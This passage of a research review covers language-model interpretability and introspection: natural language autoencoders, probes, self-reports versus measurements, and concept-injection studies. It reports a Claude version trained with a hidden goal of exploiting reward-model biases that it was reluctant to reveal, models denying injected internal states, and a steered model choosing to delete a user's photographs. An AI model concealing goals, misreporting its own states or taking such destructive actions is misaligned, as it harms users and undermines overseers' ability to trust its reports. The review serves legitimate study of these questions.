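Some of the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one test, a system prompt implied that Claude Opus 4.6 would be rewarded for even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by pushing the model towards the word "penalty".

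The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text, so the accuracy of claims about the model's own thinking is unknown.

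Training does little to remove such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still be wrong about it. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector for every chronicle of the same dynasty, training barely penalizes the verbalizer for naming the wrong one.

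Two tests on released NLAs support this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions fitted a hidden state better. The NLA's own description fitted better than descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than versions of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true. Where the original claim was itself invented, neither claim was true, so the 60.2 percent may slightly understate the reconstructor's accuracy.

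In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states. Only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflected the hidden states, because the method also missed most instances of a topic the states were known to contain. Still, probes recovered the general subject of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the details were probably never in the hidden states, and the verbalizer filled them in to suit the subject.

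A description can also be correct without reflecting what the model represented. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess things such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its hidden states than from the essay itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model didn't report when it read the text. But *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns that a verbalizer may recover the input text from the hidden state and then answer from its own knowledge. The verbalizer may therefore have worked out the author's native language itself.

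### Representations with no human concept

All these methods assume that human language can describe a hidden state, even if the description is long. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) question that assumption. They suggest that models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. A representation doesn't qualify just because it has no name. One of their imagined examples, a feature that makes distant tokens share a letter, has no name but can be explained in a sentence. In the stronger cases, researchers could locate a representation and predict its effects without being able to explain what it represents.

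Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Any set of possible hidden states defines a distinction between states in the set and states outside it. If there are infinitely many possible hidden states, there are uncountably many such sets. Finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so most of the sets have no finite description.

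The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a thermometer. If temperature can take any real value, most sets of temperatures have no finite description either, and that is no evidence that thermometers have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most sets without a finite description are arbitrary and play no part in a model's computation. They also note that a real computer has finitely many states, so every set has a description in principle, though it may be impossibly long. The argument allows for xeno-representations but gives no reason to expect one in a particular model.

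Researchers look for concepts in models using probes, which need labels that people have chosen, and lenses, which can return only tokens or phrases. Because of these limits, repeatedly finding familiar concepts is weak evidence that models contain nothing else.

Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments and identify no actual xeno-representation. They call their examples hypothetical. In one, they ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two vectors have a midpoint, but it is not known whether a model ever uses this one.

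They do propose a way to search. A candidate should recur across many texts, and changing it should have specific effects that random changes don't have. Attempts to describe it should give weak or inconsistent results. This last requirement will be the hardest to interpret, since researchers may just not have thought of the right description yet. The twisted curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states might have looked like a good candidate to someone who didn't know that it tracks the number of characters in a line.

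## What models say about themselves compared with what can be measured

Researchers can examine a model from outside with probes, lenses and generated descriptions, while users ask the model directly. A model's reply about its own knowledge, abilities, states or processes is a self-report. Researchers can check some self-reports against measurements of the same model.

A mismatch can come from at least three faults:

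1. An unexpressed state: the model represents the right answer but doesn't write it.
2. A learned guess: the model has no usable representation of what it describes, so it writes what people usually write in that situation.
3. A knowing falsehood: the model represents the truth and writes something else in order to mislead.

A self-report can also be false because it accurately expresses an internal state that is wrong, as may happen when a model generates the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists.

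### Working out what a request needs

A chatbot that can search the web or book flights has to work out what a request needs before it picks a tool. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits this into three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing, such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. For "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" the labels are yes, no and no.

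They trained a probe for each question on 1,600 labelled requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They also asked the model for the labels, giving it written definitions and four worked examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 920 new requests:

| Question | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.28% | 78.80% |
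| Needs processing | 97.28% | 88.80% |
| Changes something | 99.24% | 98.04% |
| All three | 94.02% | 68.04% |

Across this and three other models of similar size, the gap for all three labels ranged from 25 to 38 points.

The comparison is unfair to the models, as Choo and colleagues partly acknowledge. The labels follow the researchers' own conventions, which the probe could learn from 1,600 examples. The gap is widest for outside information, where the convention is least obvious. For example, the question "Which department has the largest number of employees?" is labelled as needing outside information, though a reader could assume that the staff list is already at hand.

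The paper's baselines show how much the training examples matter. Three classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 examples but saw only the text of the requests. They got all three labels right 83 to 86 percent of the time. The best of them beat Llama's answers by 18 points, a lead that can't come from information inside Llama. That leaves only about 8 of the 26 points to attribute to the hidden states.

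The model's activations do add information beyond the text of the request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that quotes a report called "Current Stock" and asks for a number printed in it, the probe got 60.45 percent fully right and the best text classifier 38.64 percent. But Choo and colleagues didn't ask the models to label these requests, so the models' own answers can't be compared with the probe's where the comparison would be most informative. A fairer test would fine-tune the model to answer, using the same 1,600 examples. The study also did not test whether the model uses this information when it picks a tool.

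### Facts a model recognises but never writes

Facts make a better test than invented categories, because a model has had the chance to learn them in training. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

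The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, in this case the output of a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

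They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
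|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. In about 9 percent of questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

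Some of those cases may be luck. A random ranking of six candidates, as in the Volvo example, puts the correct answer first one time in six, though this is less likely with longer lists. A more basic limit is that the probe uses a hidden state formed after the model has processed "Volvo Buses". Recognising an answer is easier than retrieving it, for models as well as people. When Gemma outputs "BMW", its hidden state may not represent "Volvo Buses" at all, in which case the model isn't failing to express an answer it represents at that moment.

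The practical gain was also small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among the samples, so much of the difficulty lies in generating the right answer.

### A falsehood that survives until someone asks

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found that whether a model states a fact it has learned can depend on the form of the question. They tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, on 25 facts. When a prompt assumed a falsehood, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France", the model answered as if it were true for 18 of the 25. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got only one to four wrong, depending on the wording.

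The two kinds of prompt differ in what they request as well as in how they present the falsehood. The first kind is a request for a population, so a model that gives one has answered the question, even if it should have corrected the premise. Still, the model evidently had access to most of these facts, since it could state them when asked.

The J-lens ranked the right name among its top ten in 25 of the 29 wrong answers. The ranking alone is limited evidence, because "Paris" may rank high in any text about the capital of France. So Davide and Collovà removed the direction of the false name from the hidden states in those 25 cases. This corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none.

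Removing "London" also makes that word hard to write, so the model may just have written its next candidate. But that candidate was often correct, which is decent evidence of an unexpressed state. The test covers only correct answers that are a single token, so it favours famous names.

They also trained a probe to tell true premises from false ones. It reached 77 percent accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected no answers. However, they removed the direction only from layers 19 to 29, where such probes were about 61 percent accurate, which makes the null result less striking.

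### Explaining how it added two numbers

A model may do something well without representing how it does it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable approximation, followed how its features influenced one another, and checked the main influences by changing the original model.

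"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two pathways work in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

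The model's account is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 separately. But the researchers found no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the model's rough estimate. They have good evidence that the model looks up 6 plus 9. The same lookup feature helps it predict the year in a journal citation by adding volume 36 to 1959, and when the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They can be less certain that the model doesn't carry, since their approximation of the model misses parts of its computation, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

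Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to add in a different way from how it learned to explain addition. Training shaped the pathways that do the addition because they produced right answers, whereas the model's explanation imitates ones that people wrote, and looks like a fluent, learned guess. Nothing required the model to describe its own pathways, so it may contain no accurate account of them that a better question could elicit.

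*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example of a false self-report that can be identified without circuit tracing. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to read aloud, but human writers often describe doing so.

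### Grammar judgements against the model's own probabilities

Linguists learn about a speaker's grammar by asking whether sentences sound right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this works for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical, and measured each model's preference directly:

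direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Then they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a second preference from the probabilities of its answers. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence much more often than chance would. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by the direct method, and larger ones did better when asked. But agreement between the two methods was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

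A model could have some access to its own probabilities even if its answers agree with them only weakly. To test this, Song and colleagues compared each model with very similar ones, such as the same model trained from a different random start. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them better than they match a similar model's. They found no such advantage. They also found none when they asked models to choose the better next word, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there is no right answer to make all the models choose the same word.

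These results are a good reason not to treat a model's grammar judgements as reports of its probabilities. They are weaker evidence about self-reports in general, because a model can answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" from what it has learned about English grammar, without consulting its own probabilities. Near-twins also have such similar probabilities that a small advantage would be hard to detect.

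In *Looking Inward* (2024), however, Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as a reply's second character. The models did this better than other models fine-tuned on the same replies. Song and colleagues object that the comparison did not control for how similar the models were to begin with. The advantage also disappeared for properties of longer replies, and the models were no better than others at predicting whether a hint would sway them. This may be because a model can work out a very short reply within its layers but has no room for a long one.

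### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's second example concerns sampling temperature, which has no human counterpart for the model to imitate. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It wrote a plain fact and answered "LOW" at a low temperature, and wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH" at a high one. They count this as introspection in a minimal sense, because the report is accurate and the state it describes helped cause the report. They give examples but no accuracy rate, and note that the model was sometimes wrong.

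Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too weak. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read it. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

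Four GPT and Gemini models were asked to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, which used only clearly low and clearly high settings, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

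So these reports are guesses from visible text. The failure was predictable because the system applies the temperature to the logits after the last layer. No hidden state contains the setting, and the only evidence of it is in the sampled tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models can report states they do hold.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a model to have "strict privileged access" to a fact. The model must be able to recover the fact because its internal states encode it, and an outsider who sees only the model's input and output must be unable to recover it reliably. Few natural self-reports cleanly test both conditions, which is one reason researchers also inject states they choose into models.

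### What would count as deception

Davide and Collovà's results don't support their description of Minerva's behaviour as "behavioral hypocrisy". Minerva corrected most of the same falsehoods when a prompt asked for the truth, so it probably wasn't concealing the truth.

To show that a model knowingly states a falsehood, researchers would need evidence that it represents the truth while writing the false statement, and that it writes the statement because of its effect on the reader. A mismatch between a probe's result and the model's answer is evidence about only the first condition, and often weak evidence. To test the second, researchers could vary what the model stands to gain from misleading someone and see whether the false statement appears and disappears accordingly.

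None of the studies above showed that a model was lying. Gemma had no apparent reason to hide who makes a bus. In the addition example, nothing indicates that Claude represented its real method in a form it could have reported, so it may not have been withholding anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case that looks more like lying. Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, an answer given without regard for whether it is true. Such an answer is also closer to a learned guess than to a lie.

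The same page mentions an experiment that comes nearer to deception. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but its internal features showed it. The researchers already knew about the goal because they had trained it into the model, and they could see that the model was reluctant to reveal it. They have neither advantage when they find a mismatch between what an ordinary model says and what they measure inside it, so the mismatch can't establish deception or rule it out.

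## Planting a state inside a model and asking it to report

When researchers choose a model's internal state, they know what a true report of it would be. They did this by training a hidden goal into Claude, but they can also change the hidden states directly. For example, they add a vector for bread while the model reads a text that never mentions bread, and ask whether it detects anything. They then compare its answers with those it gives when they add nothing.

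### Concept injection

The standard version of this test comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published online in October 2025. The vector for bread is the hidden state after "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words, as in the J-lens experiments. Lindsey adds it to the hidden state at one layer with a strength α:

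h′ = h + α · v(bread)

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, names the right concept, and claims a detection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write about bread, read its own words and infer that bread was the injected concept.

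Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, no Claude model in public use claimed to detect one.

In some failures, the injected concept still appeared in the model's answer. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters", it began to deny the injection, wrote the word partway through, and changed its answer. At high injection strengths, the model stopped answering the question and wrote about the concept.

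The injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also report a detection because doing so lets it write a word it was already likely to write. So in another version, Lindsey let the model name any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was almost unchanged, at 18 percent of 50 trials.

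However, the prompt's explanation clearly helps. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs of the injected concept.

### What Lindsey counts as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different report.
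3. That influence is internal and does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that representation.

Concept injection tests the first three criteria well, but the fourth is much harder to test. Suppose researchers inject "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because such answers usually start that way, and then "love" because the injected vector makes that word more likely. If they instead ask whether it has an injected thought, the model needs a further step to answer, since the vector for "love" doesn't make "yes" more likely. Lindsey regards success on this question as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

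In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's answer to an unrelated question with the word "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector at earlier positions, the model called the word intentional. Its answers about its intentions evidently depend on its earlier hidden states and not only on the text. These answers can also mislead, because Lindsey had written the word that the model called intentional.

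### Detection that the answer leaves out

Smaller models seemed to fail the test until researchers examined their output probabilities. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), Theia Vogel tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. Vogel injected the concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection and asked the question in a second message. The model could therefore use the injection only by attending to the earlier positions, and it had written nothing that could reveal the concept.

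The model answered that there was no injected thought. But the probability of "yes" as its next word depended on the injection, and strongly on what else the prompt contained:

| Text added to the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| A case that models can access their earlier states | 0.76% | 53.1% |
| The same case, with the injection's location misstated | 3.3% | 22.3% |
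| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

The added case consisted of a short technical argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

*Latent Introspection*, a follow-up by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), used nine concepts and 24 prompts. On average, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent with the plain prompt, and from 0.8 to 39.9 percent with the added case. The best prompt asked, after a stretch of filler, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without describing the injection. The model was right 84 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A prompt that wrongly described the change as retraining worked about as well as one that described it correctly, so the model probably had no information about how the researchers had changed it.

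The effect of prompting also varies between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the added case lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to trace the probability of "yes" through the model's layers. With an injection, it rose from about layer 48, approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The drop suggests suppression, though a default answer can easily produce the same pattern, as the letter-counting studies showed. The lens also showed some probability on "yes" in Vogel's runs without an injection, and neither study changed the last layers to test whether that restored correct answers.

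Better evidence that something suppresses "yes" answers comes from another model, Gemma3-27B, which Macar, Yang and colleagues studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' account of that study, deleting directions linked to refusals raised the model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Macar and colleagues also conclude that the ability to report injections comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That stage may therefore teach a model both to answer questions about injections and to deny them.

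Injection can also change the model's answers to questions unrelated to introspection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. The probability hardly changed for plain factual questions. The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is larger than any of these shifts, but the model's uncertainty about how to answer could explain some of it.

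### Detecting something without identifying it

If a model detects an injected thought by observing it, its wrong guesses should at least be related to the right answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in a few dozen runs without an injection. Depending on the layer where a concept was injected, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 percent.

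"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3 percent of Llama's. The other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

Three further experiments point the same way:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the injected word, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the visible word caused no false alarms.
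- They stopped injecting at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detections almost as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They counted words. "Apple" came about 12 words into the reply, and correct names came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

So the model seems to detect that something is unusual, while the injected vector separately makes the concept's name more likely as the reply goes on. If this also applies to Claude, the successes Lindsey reports are better evidence that the model detected something than that it identified the concept.

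Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found signs that the content does survive. After removing the injection, they asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, the lens recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept it was. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection leaves traces, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. With the prompt that worked best for naming the concept, the model detected injections no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it detects and names the concept in a single act of observation.

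Even a model's claim to detect something is less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where the two answers differed most, it said in 29 percent of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought more often than either of these, so a bias toward saying yes explains only part of the result at that layer. For small models, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, reject the yes-or-no test because the injection biases the answer.

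### Odd prompts mistaken for injections

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, meaning that the right answer cannot be inferred from the input alone. Success must also depend on the model representing something about its own representations, a condition close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

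Some well-known tests fail the first condition. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B sees sentences with labels that researchers computed from its own hidden states, and has to label new sentences. It does well, but Singh and colleagues matched its performance with a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, so the task can be done well without access to the hidden states. In another version, they trained the probe that produces the labels on shuffled data, so the labels still came from the hidden states but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

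Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because nothing in the text shows what the researchers injected. Singh and colleagues object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the second is true, by telling the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept, without editing its hidden states.

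Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the ordinary test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. Both also often labelled the odd prompts as injections, a mild failure since the only other choice was that nothing had happened. When Singh and colleagues added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose that nothing had happened.

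This is strong evidence against taking "I detect an injected thought" literally in these models, but it doesn't show that they have no access to their states. A person might correctly notice feeling strange without knowing whether a drug or a bad night's sleep caused it. Singh and colleagues treat distinguishing between causes as a separate ability. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

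### How a model locates an injection

A stricter task is to have the model locate the injection. The forum post *Introspection via localization* describes a test in which one of several sentences receives the injection and the model is asked which one. A reader then tried a control on Qwen 2.5 14B, asking which of five sentences was "abstract", and the model identified the injected sentence at least as well as when asked about the injection. Many of the vectors ran from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal", so the injection may have made the sentence seem more abstract. The model could therefore have been answering from the vector's meaning, without detecting that anything had been injected.

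Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published in September, used ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits before the model writes anything. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens:

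| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The scores are inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. But the models scored below chance with random vectors of the same size, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce these scores. Writing the concept's name at the position, without an injection, didn't work well either.

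They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. In each model they found two groups:

- Gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports any position. Zou and colleagues selected 32 of these, about 3 to 4 percent of all heads.
- Router heads, in one later layer, affect which position it reports. Each model has just one or two of them.

When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even when the router heads still carried the position. In another test, they started from a run without an injection and copied in gate head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

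This is a concrete way for a model to contain information about an injection while its output denies it. It also explains why some concepts are easier to report than others. The injected changes were only slightly larger for the easy concepts, but the gate heads' queries aligned with those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as well. Even a strong state can therefore go unreported if these heads read it poorly.

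Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues would want more, pointing out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports would be reliable and depend on the internal state, but nothing in the program would represent that state as its own. A few attention heads that respond to unusual vectors might be a more elaborate version of such a rule.

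### Pain states that change behaviour without a report

The clearest case of a missing report comes from two studies by Emilio Ferrara. The first, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), altered hidden states, attention heads and other components in eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from untouched ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes detected the same changes with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy in the two models for which the strength of the interventions was calibrated. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an intervention. Confidence separated the altered runs from the untouched ones with a score of 0.647.

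In November, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a change with an emotional meaning instead of an arbitrary one. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they did neutral tasks, then asked them in a new message what had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a change with no emotional content, or no change.

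The models might base their answers on their own altered writing, so Ferrara also showed each model the same conversation without the vector. The smaller models never named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording (three) and strength (four). In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when given only the text. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. At the strength used in the original pain study, keeping the vector active during the question made little difference, and the models named pain at most 1.9 percent of the time.

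The information was there when the models answered. At that position, a linear probe told pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 percent from the text alone. It also affected what the models did. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp:

| Vector added | Chose to delete the photographs |
|---|---|
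| None | 0.0% |
| Pain | 80.2% |
| Sadness | 29.2% |
| Random | 22.5% |
| Fear | 3.2% |

In a related version, the destructive button would supposedly bring the model relief, and the other button did nothing. Sadness led to harmful choices more often than pain did, and the order of the buttons strongly affected the model's choices. Afterwards, the model named pain in none of its 1,212 reports, including the 373 that followed a harmful choice.

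The researchers call this vector "pain", which may not be the best name. When Llama completed "I feel:" with the vector active, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never a word for physical pain, so a model that chose another label might not have been wrong. But most of the answers were that nothing had changed, which is false whatever the vector is called. The smaller models didn't report pain when they could describe their state freely, either.

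A bigger gap is that Ferrara's prompts included nothing like the long background text that made such a difference to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a close relative of the largest model in the study. Ferrara's result therefore shows that ordinary questions fail to reveal the state, but a better prompt might.

### How much a yes or a no is worth

The success rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers have injected a concept into Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, and count the 80 percent of trials that were not successes as denials. If the model denies an injection, the probability that there was one is

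0.8 / (0.8 + 1.0) = 44%

The denial lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the plain prompt, it stays at 50.0 percent. Ferrara's models were almost as uninformative about pain. A missing report is therefore very weak evidence that a state is absent, unless researchers have first shown that the model reports that kind of state when it is present.

A yes is worth more. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which gives

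0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03) = 87%

This applies only inside the experiment. Nobody injects thoughts in ordinary conversations, so nearly every claim to detect one there would be a false alarm, even if such claims are rare.

A correct yes also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have responded to a general irregularity, and the injected vector may have supplied the concept's name. The rest of the reply deserves even less trust. Opus 4.1 described the injected "all caps" concept as overly intense and standing out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

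### Training models to report

The most direct way to get reliable reports is to train for them. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to report injections. The model then correctly named "volcano", a concept that was not in that training.

Ferrara also trained models to report the injected states, using transcripts whose text was the same whichever state was injected. On new tasks, the models named the states they had trained on in nearly every trial, but they mostly failed to name states that Ferrara had left out of training. When the question used the same wording as in training, Llama named none of the new states correctly and Qwen at most 6 percent. Qwen reported every case of sadness as pain, the closest state in its training. These models had learned something more like a probe with a fixed set of labels than a general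 ability to describe their states. The training may also have built a new path from state to words, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the original model could have reported.

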